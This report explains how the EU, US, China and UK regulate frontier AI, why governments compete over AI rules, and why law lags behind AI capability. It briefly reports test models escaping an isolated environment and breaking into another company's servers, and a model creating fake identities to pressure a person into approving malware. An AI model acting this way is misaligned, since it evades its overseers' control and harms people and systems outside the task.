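# National AI regulation and the international AI summits: why countries compete to set rules and why the rules fall behind

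## What do governments mean by regulating frontier AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, orders, standards and promises that governments use to try to control how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Union (EU) adopted the first broad AI law in 2024. The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI as of December 2026, although its government had by then forced one company to take two models offline. The EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom do the most to shape the rules for the largest developers, but they do not all mean the same thing by regulation.

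### Frontier models and how companies make them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering scientific questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Because this definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 has since fallen behind it without changing. This makes the definition awkward for lawmakers who need a fixed test of which companies a rule covers.

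*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make a frontier AI model. The model's core is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers ("weights") to turn an input into an output. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for the kind of answer they want. They then build a system by joining the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. Few companies try to develop a leading system from scratch,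 because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, and before anyone outside the company knows much about it. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover this earlier use.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. One can estimate it by multiplying four quantities:

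training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that capacity in use × training time in seconds

A company that trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity will perform about 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). This is the threshold at which the EU's law presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. Epoch AI, a research group whose data fill much of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), estimates training compute this way when it knows the hardware details. When it doesn't, it calculates the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, or, if it can't do that, infers it from test scores. Outsiders can therefore estimate the training compute of models whose makers no longer publish their size.

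But training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer, and that extra calculation doesn't count as training compute. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to get much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations.

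Models also differ in who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download and run the model. (Strictly, an open-source release also includes the training code and data.) Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, 45 were available only through a programming interface. Open weights let researchers examine a model, let poorer users adapt it to, say, a minority language, and let a hospital keep its data on its own machines. They also let a malicious user retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, and everyone loses access the same day, but no such order works on an open-weight model once people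 have downloaded it. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### The harms governments cite

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three classes, and governments mostly argue in the same terms.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. For example, a criminal might use one to find flaws in a bank's software and write the code to exploit them. Worry about such attacks grew sharply in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking ability.

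A malfunction causes harm that nobody intended. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) describes a case in which models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently without being told to target it. Loss of control, the gravest malfunction, goes well beyond this case. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

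Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean effects on society that arise from wide use of AI, even when each model works as its maker intended. In early 2026 the evidence showed no fall in overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for something else, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

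Governments weigh these harms differently. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, October 2024) found the EU most concerned with privacy, ethics and individual rights, China with keeping AI in line with "core socialist values", and the United States with disinformation and elections. By the summer of 2026, cyberattacks had become the main concern of American policy.

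### The instruments, from statute to promise

A statute is a law adopted by a legislature, and adopting one usually takes years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. American states can move faster, but their laws may also impose duties that start long after the vote. *United States*, Tam's survey of the field from a lawyer's perspective, notes that California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. Three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three, and most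 of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that breaks a statute faces fines or court orders, which it can contest before a judge.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the president's staff can draft one in weeks. A company that ignores an order generally breaks no law, unless the order uses a power that a statute already grants. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a frontier model. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) describe the timetable in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Orders are also easy to undo, and Trump had earlier revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. China's nearest equivalent is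 stronger because its ministries issue rules that bind companies directly, as they did for AI-generated fakes in November 2022.

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. The US Commerce Department can impose one under its existing powers, so it can act within days. Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties, PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The official in charge of export controls later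 told a congressional committee that the step had not required review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported.

An export control of this kind formally ranks below a presidential order, but it affected the company much more. The order of 2 June asked for cooperation, while the letter of 12 June took two products off the market. Acting this quickly has drawbacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by the president less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The episode fits that description fairly well, since the government did not publish the letter and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks.

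Technical standards are detailed specifications, for example of how to test a system or document its risks. Committees of engineers from companies, universities and national standards bodies write them by consensus, which often takes two or three years. A company can ignore a standard without penalty unless a law or contract refers to it. EU law often refers to standards. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its product is presumed to comply with the law; otherwise, the manufacturer must show that it complies in some other way.

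A code of practice serves a similar purpose but is less formal. Officials, outside experts and companies draft it together, usually within months. The EU's code for general-purpose AI took about ten months and is not binding in itself. Its signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A developer is not fined for refusing to sign, but the duties in the AI Act still apply to it.

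Voluntary commitments are the fastest kind of regulation to make, but the weakest in law. Companies write them, alone or with a government, in days or weeks. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and official displeasure, but no court will enforce it. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

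Official displeasure matters more when the government has other ways to act against a company. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic and at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a think tank critical of the administration, treats this as proof that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The timing supports that reading, but OpenAI's statement mentions the request and no threat, so the claim that the company felt compelled remains a plausible inference.

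### Where the developers are

A government can use these instruments only on companies within its reach, and the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count is a curated selection and includes models well short of the frontier. Fewer companies compete at the frontier itself, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The gap between the two leading countries' best models is smaller than the count suggests. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026.

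The United States therefore has the most direct power. The companies, most of their staff and a large share of their data centres are under its jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about foreign users, the company shut off both models for every customer to comply. China has similar power over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but little over American developers.

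The EU has few frontier developers but a market of some 450 million people, and the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model there, wherever they are based. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission can ultimately threaten to fine a company or shut it out of the EU market, which works as long as the company wants to sell there.

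Britain has neither a comparable market nor many developers, but companies find it useful to draw on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute was testing Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 when the model created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware, an incident included in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The institute needs developers' consent to test their models, because no British statute requires them to hand one over.

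The EU relies on a single broad statute that sorts uses of AI by risk and adds duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The United States rejects "overly burdensome regulation", in the words of the White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its federal government works through orders, export controls and company promises, while some states pass their own laws. China regulates one use of AI at a time, through binding ministry rules, and leaves local governments and companies to compete in developing the technology. The United Kingdom tests frontier models and has no general AI law.

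## Why do governments compete to set AI rules?

Each of these four governments considers the other three when it writes its rules. An official drafting a new duty for AI developers has to ask whether they will take their business elsewhere, and whether other countries will copy the duty or undercut it. Regulatory competition means choosing rules to attract business or to get other countries to adopt the same rules. It can become a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules to avoid losing business to the others, but it can also make rules stricter. Economists and lawyers developed much of the theory while writing about towns, company law and car emissions, long before anyone proposed to regulate AI.

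### Towns and company law

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal which public services they want by moving between towns. A town can't learn this from sales, as a shop does, because it can't sell policing to one resident at a time. Residents also have a reason to understate their wishes if they expect to be taxed according to them. But parents may choose a town with high taxes and good schools, and if lifeguards' wages rise, taxes rise in towns with beaches and some residents who never swim will leave. Towns too small to run their services cheaply try to attract newcomers, so they compete much as shops do.

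This works only under strong assumptions. People must be free to move, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. They must not depend on a local job, so Tiebout assumed that everyone lives on dividends. And one town's policy must not affect its neighbours. Tiebout admitted that real towns don't meet this last condition: a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour neglects policing. He accepted that a larger unit of government might have to take over where such spillovers are large.

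American company law comes closer to a market in rules. A company can register in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. Most large companies have chosen the small state of Delaware. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that company registrations supplied an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, and at least 20% from 1992. Other states mostly compete defensively, by updating their own laws so that local companies stay registered there.

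Lawyers have argued since the 1970s about who benefits when US states compete to attract companies through corporate law. William Cary wrote in 1974 that managers choose the state where a company incorporates, so Delaware pleases managers at shareholders' expense and other states follow it in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company under bad law. The company would then struggle to raise money until it failed or a buyer took it over and replaced the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a law that suited shareholders.

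Romano concludes that the data mostly support Winter. But she also points out that company law has no significant spillovers, because managers and shareholders bear its costs and benefits themselves. AI can harm outsiders. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack has no shares to sell and no say in where the developer is based, so Delaware's example gives little reason to trust competition with safety rules. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) says he thinks the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. National governments have no such authority above them, which is another reason for caution.

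### How two governments both end up lax

To see how a race to the bottom works, suppose that governments A and B each choose strict or lax AI rules. Each scores the outcome by adding up safety, investment and tax revenue. In each cell, A's score comes first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If government B is strict, government A gets a payoff of 3 by being strict too, but 4 by being lax, because it attracts investment away from B. If B is lax, A gets 0 by staying strict, since it loses business and still suffers harm from systems built under B's rules. It gets 1 by being lax. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up lax with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to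 stay strict doesn't solve it, because each government gains by breaking the promise.

Strict rules on both sides are stable if a government that loosens its rules alone gets less than 3. For example, B might respond to lax rules in A by closing its market to A's products, which lowers A's payoff by 2 points. A lone lax government then gets 2, so neither side gains by abandoning strict rules. However, lax rules on both sides are also stable, because a government that tightens its rules alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each government will therefore be strict only if it expects the other to be. For the lax outcome to stop being stable, a lone strict government must get more than 1. If it gets 2, and a lone lax government also gets 2, strict rules are the better choice whatever the other side does.

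### When strict rules spread

There is some evidence that a government can benefit from setting stricter rules than others. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel described the California effect. California is a large market with strict environmental rules, which carmakers must meet to sell there. Making one kind of car for the whole country is cheaper than making two, so exporters and their home governments can move towards the stricter rule.

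The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that virtually all scholars who have studied the race to the bottom dispute it. The evidence for a race to the top is more mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that emission standards in developing countries that export cars to stricter markets were consistent with such a race. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of American states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. The effect may well be stronger for rules on traded products than for rules on factories.

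Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea to the EU, whose rules often spread abroad without any treaty. The shorter version of her argument, *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions for this:

- The market must be large compared with the other places where a company can sell. An EU directive on recyclable car parts had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean makers adjusted to it.
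- The government must have the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, if necessary by shutting a company out.
- It must prefer stricter rules than other governments do. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell everywhere, so a laxer rule has no pull.
- The rules must apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the product rules are, while capital may leave if taxes are too high.
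- Companies must find it impossible or too expensive to keep different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

When companies apply an EU rule worldwide for these reasons, Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect may follow, as exporters that already meet the rule lobby their own governments to adopt it so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same cost.

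The EU meets the first three conditions fairly well for AI. The fourth holds for sales to European users but not for training models, which a developer can do on another continent. Non-divisibility is the most doubtful condition. A developer can switch off a feature for European users far more easily than a carmaker can design another engine, but training a separate model for Europe would be expensive.

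### What a company does with a strict rule

Whether a rule spreads therefore depends on whether companies save money by applying it everywhere. Suppose the European market is worth 10 to an AI developer, complying with European rules costs 2, and making a separate version for Europe costs another 3. If the developer applies the European rules to its product everywhere, it saves those 3 but loses 1 in other markets, where the product becomes slightly less attractive.

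| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | 10 − 2 − 1 | 7 |
| Sell a separate version in Europe | 10 − 2 − 3 | 5 |
| Leave Europe | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers the developer complies worldwide, and the European rule becomes global without any other government adopting it. The developer splits its product if extending compliance worldwide would add more cost than making a separate version. If the added cost were 5, for example, complying everywhere would yield 3, while the separate version would still yield 5. The developer leaves the market if the market is worth less than the cheapest way of serving it. Here the cheapest way costs 2 + 1 = 3, so a country with the same rules and a market worth 2.5 would lose the product. A market worth 10 would lose it only if the basic cost of compliance rose above 9.

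A developer can also stay and break the rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat regulation as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the result too costly can withdraw. Often some companies comply while others don't, because regulators lack the skill or the political will to close loopholes.

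In the example, a developer that ignores the rule saves the 3 it would have spent on worldwide compliance, so evasion pays if the expected fine is below 3. With a fine of 20 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is 2 and evasion yields 8, more than any honest option. The regulator can deter evasion by raising the fine above 30 or by catching more than 15% of offenders.

Companies have made most of these choices, as Lancieri and colleagues show. Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Google and Meta pulled out of China because they would not comply with its censorship laws. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their newest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Delaying a launch costs less than leaving for good and also puts pressure on the regulator.

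Companies also play governments off against each other and try to shape the rules in their own interest, which political economists call regulatory capture. Lancieri and colleagues cite the French developer Mistral as a partial example in the EU. They consider capture the greatest danger, since governments might end up with similar rules simply because companies got their way everywhere.

The same authors describe four possible outcomes for the world: different national rules that companies can live with, international harmonisation, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for all (a Brussels effect), and complete fragmentation. They think harmonisation and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for matters such as training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively with allies. Fragmentation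 would hurt small countries most. If conflicting rules require a separate version for every market, the developer in the example pays 2 + 3 = 5 to enter each market and abandons any worth less than 5.

### Moving first or waiting

A government has a motive to write AI rules if they may spread to other countries. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, sets out the argument for moving first. Country A adopts requirements for AI systems, and its companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that want to sell in A must meet them too, which puts them at a disadvantage to competitors that sell only in B. They lobby B's government for similar requirements. B eventually adopts them, but as a rule-taker, and its other companies must catch up with those in A, which have already paid for the change.

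As Smuha acknowledges, the argument holds only if A has a large market that is open to trade. It also depends on B's exporters lobbying for stricter rules at home. They could instead ask their government to press A for looser rules, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the Trump administration has pressed allies to adopt its deregulatory approach. The promised head start is also worth less if A has few companies in the industry, as is the case for the EU in frontier AI.

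Exporting rules was nevertheless an early European ambition. In June 2019 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said that the next European Commission should produce AI rules similar to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that many countries had imitated. This was more deliberate than the influence abroad that Bradford had described five years earlier, which she thought was mostly a by-product of building the EU's internal market.

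Early rules can also help domestic companies by making their legal duties clear and giving customers a reason to trust their products. Smuha cites a survey by Capgemini, a consulting firm, in which consumers said they were more loyal to companies that they considered ethical in their use of AI and more willing to buy from them. This is weak evidence, because people don't always buy what they say they would. But an early law gives companies certainty only as long as legislators don't change it, and the EU has already postponed some of the AI Act's main duties.

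Governments also compete for prestige. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, thinks that setting a global standard appeals most to governments that are behind in the technology, such as the EU and, to a lesser degree, China. A government needs lawyers and a market to write rules, but it doesn't need a frontier developer. Governments seek the same kind of influence in technical standards bodies such as ISO and IEC. When these two set up a sub-committee for AI, China and the United States fought over who would lead it, because a standard that matches what home companies already do saves them money.

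A government that waits can watch how other countries' rules work, copy the good ones and avoid serious mistakes. Neuillé's example of a mistake is China's regulation on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images and sound. China's internet regulator issued it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Millions of people were soon using a kind of product the regulation barely anticipated, and in July 2023 the regulator issued a second set of rules, this time for "generative AI".

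Neuillé calls the first regulation obsolete, but that doesn't show that China was wrong to move early. China had already issued labelling duties when ChatGPT appeared, although they were not yet in force, and it added to them in less than eight months. An early mistake does less harm when a government can correct it easily, and a ministry can issue new rules much faster than the EU can amend a statute. Waiting also has drawbacks, since people remain unprotected in the meantime and companies build their products around another government's rules. Britain gives up less influence by waiting than the EU would, because its market is too small to make developers change their products worldwide.

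### Racing to build and racing to regulate

Governments compete both to have their countries develop and use AI faster than others and to set the rules for it. Smuha, writing before the EU had proposed its AI Act, expected the race to build AI to encourage regulation. She reasoned that people would hesitate to use systems they didn't trust, so a country that wanted to lead would need some protective rules. She saw no ruthless race to the bottom at the time.

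By 2025 many politicians were drawing the opposite conclusion. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race to build AI "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that year, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Companies told the US government much the same. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies may have been sincere, but they also stood to gain from lighter rules. Many Democrats agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but argued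 that well-designed rules would help.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though the evidence is thinner because officials there debate policy in private. President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology whose core parts China must master itself. The final July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that the draft had applied to all providers. They kept security assessments, the requirement to file algorithms with the regulator and the duty to respect "core socialist values". Officials therefore loosened the rules that slowed companies but kept those that protect the party's control over speech.

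Fear of this kind changes the scores in the two-government table. If each government comes to believe that falling behind in AI would be a national disaster, it expects −5 instead of 0 for being strict alone, and 8 instead of 4 for being lax alone. A penalty of 2 for undercutting was enough before, but now the penalty has to exceed 5. This can happen without any change in the technology, because governments act on the scores they expect.

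Abiri thinks governments expect the wrong payoffs. He argues that a lead in AI doesn't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes that rules slow innovation, and he expects a lax country to suffer from the cyberattacks and biological weapons that unregulated models make easier. If he is right, undercutting is worth less than 3, and two strict governments have no reason to relax their rules. His evidence on the performance gap is strong, though a lead of a few months could still matter if a developer used it to speed up its own research. On innovation, he relies largely on studies of environmental rules, which may not apply to AI.

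ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) takes the other side. The think tank argues that the EU and countries such as Japan, India and Brazil have aimed similar rules at the same few American companies. ITIF says these companies must then spend money and engineers' time on compliance, while Chinese rivals face no comparable burden at home and expand abroad. The claim that Chinese companies face a lighter burden at home is more plausible for the competition rules on large online platforms, ITIF's main complaint, than for AI, where Chinese providers have to pass security assessments. Smuha has a separate term, "competition by regulation", for the use of rules as a weapon against another country's companies, such as the American ban on buying from the Chinese company Huawei. Such a measure may be strict without protecting anyone from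 AI.

### Rules as experiments

There is still a good case for letting governments set their own AI rules. If countries try different rules, each can learn from the others' results. Americans often call their states laboratories for this reason, an image Romano takes from a 1932 Supreme Court opinion. If countries all adopt the same rule and it turns out to be bad, Smuha warns, they all make the mistake at once and have no alternative to compare it with. Countries also have different needs. One that depends on jobs AI can easily automate may want different rules from one that sells the software.

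But competition leads to good rules only under certain conditions, and Smuha doubts that AI meets them. Governments meet the first condition because they are free to decide for themselves, but the others are harder to satisfy. Comparing legal systems takes teams of specialist lawyers. Changing course is slow, especially in the EU, where 27 member states have to cooperate. Moving staff, capital and data centres between countries is expensive. Harm also crosses borders, and a government may see little reason to control a system that causes harm abroad, such as a tool for meddling in foreign elections.

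Spillovers are the main weakness of the laboratory argument. A town that sets its taxes badly loses residents and learns from it, but a country that lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model exposes everyone else to the model's risks. Changing the law later can't undo the release, because people elsewhere already have copies. Smuha adds that getting a tax rate wrong does less harm than letting AI systems misdiagnose patients or discriminate against loan applicants.

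She therefore recommends a mixture, "co-opetition", with common rules where harm crosses borders and competition elsewhere. For example, governments might agree on limits for models that can attack foreign computer networks, while each decides for itself how employers may use AI to sort job applications. Negotiators could still settle for the weakest standard that every country will accept, so Smuha wants any agreement to leave countries free to set stricter rules. She also expects binding rules with sanctions to hold better than voluntary guidelines, and in the two-government example a penalty keeps both sides strict. Where governments compete, they have to be able to replace a rule once they know it has failed. Legislatures usually take years to do so, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

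## Why does law fall behind AI?

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-changing technology and slower law the pacing problem. It is older than AI. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog sceptical of regulation, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach as saying there has always been one. Wallach and many other scholars worry because technology now changes faster than it used to.

### Acting too early or too late

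David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty of regulating new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early twentieth-century British commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, which officials could do something about. They couldn't have foreseen how mass car ownership would affect cities.

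Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to AI. EU officials proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the text. By the time researchers could study how people used chatbots, companies had built them into their products. A government can lose control of an open-weight model on the day the developer publishes the weights. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could still correct easily after discovering a mistake. He did not conclude that they should always act early.

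Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the gap between law and technology was widening because technologies were developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) disputes that law should try to keep up with technology, but agrees that rulemaking has slowed. American agencies face so many procedural steps and legal risks that they increasingly avoid making formal rules, a condition lawyers call ossification. They issue guidance or take informal enforcement action instead, which makes them less accountable to the public.

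### How a new technology upsets an old rule

The legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, compared railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, and found that they had caused four kinds of legal problem. AI causes all four, and the image of a race between law and technology doesn't explain them.

A new technology may require new laws. Legislators had no reason to write safety rules for trains before trains existed. They also had no reason to make software companies test their products for hacking skill, because ordinary software has that skill only if a programmer puts it there.

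New technology may also make existing law uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so it was clear whom a rule about "the mother" meant. Now they can be two different women. Bennett Moses notes that the word "author" becomes similarly unclear when a computer generates a work. If a language model writes a novel, the author could be the user who typed the instructions, the company that trained the model, or nobody. Drafters can prevent some uncertainty, for instance by stating whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates, but they can't settle cases that nobody has imagined yet.

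A rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive if it leaves out conduct that causes the harm it was meant to prevent. If a town bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, the ban covers a silent car but not a noisy one that flies over the park. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations has both faults. It covers an old model that cheaper ones have since overtaken, and leaves out a small distilled model with abilities that only large models had when legislators chose the number.

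Finally, a rule becomes obsolete when the assumption behind it stops being true. In 1992, the US Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but wrote it for digital tapes, so it did little for those owners once people copied music over the internet. China's "deep synthesis" regulation similarly became outdated within months. A rule can also become too expensive to enforce. In *Does Technology Require New Law?*, Friedman (2001) lists the changing cost of breaking and enforcing rules among the main ways technology affects law. Laws against fraud, for example, are harder to enforce now that swindlers can use AI to write convincing emails.

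### Where the time goes

Governments have to notice a problem before they can act on it, and much of the evidence is inside companies. Neuillé notes that governments helped fund and shape the early internet, whereas private companies have paid for almost all recent AI development. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of the study, saying it could help competitors. Such visits also depend on the company's consent. Public reporting is slow too. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they had to update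 their first international safety report within nine months.

Drafting takes time because officials must define what they are regulating. Smuha describes an "AI effect" in which people stop calling a technology intelligent once they get used to it, so the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to keep it relevant. A vague definition does more damage in a statute than in a strategy paper because who can be fined depends on the statute's wording.

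The main constraint on AI law is getting proposals adopted, which requires a majority and, in the EU, agreement between the Parliament and the member states. There is no shortage of proposals. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and American state legislators introduced nearly 700 in 2024 alone.

Technical standards then add most of another two or three years, because the committees can't finish until the law is fairly settled. Standards for frontier models are also harder to write, because many of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that the standards will bind.

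To comply, companies then have to change products, keep new records and hire auditors, so legislators usually grant a grace period, such as the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act. If the standards are late, companies have a good argument for delaying the duties too.

Enforcement comes last. A regulator must hire people who understand the models, then discover a breach, collect evidence and defend its decision in court. An appeal can add years, and the company may replace the model several times in that period. Some of these stages can overlap, but a delay in one often holds up the next.

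### How far AI moves in the meantime

Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months. In the meantime the measure grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(L/d)

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled humans need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a human's.

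METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and about every 197 days since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The table applies both January estimates to delays of different lengths.

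| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 131 days | Growth if doubling takes 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (drafting an executive order) | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 8 months (between China's two regulations) | 3.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 16 months (a postponement) | 13-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 40 months (the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force) | 630-fold | 73-fold |

At the faster rate, if models could do one-hour tasks when officials proposed a law, they would be able to do 630-hour tasks, or nearly four months of full-time work, when the law came into force 40 months later.

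Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so 13-fold growth over 16 months would become about 170-fold. The doubling time may be falling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. These scores don't measure time horizons, though, so one can't simply divide the 131-day doubling time by 1.9.

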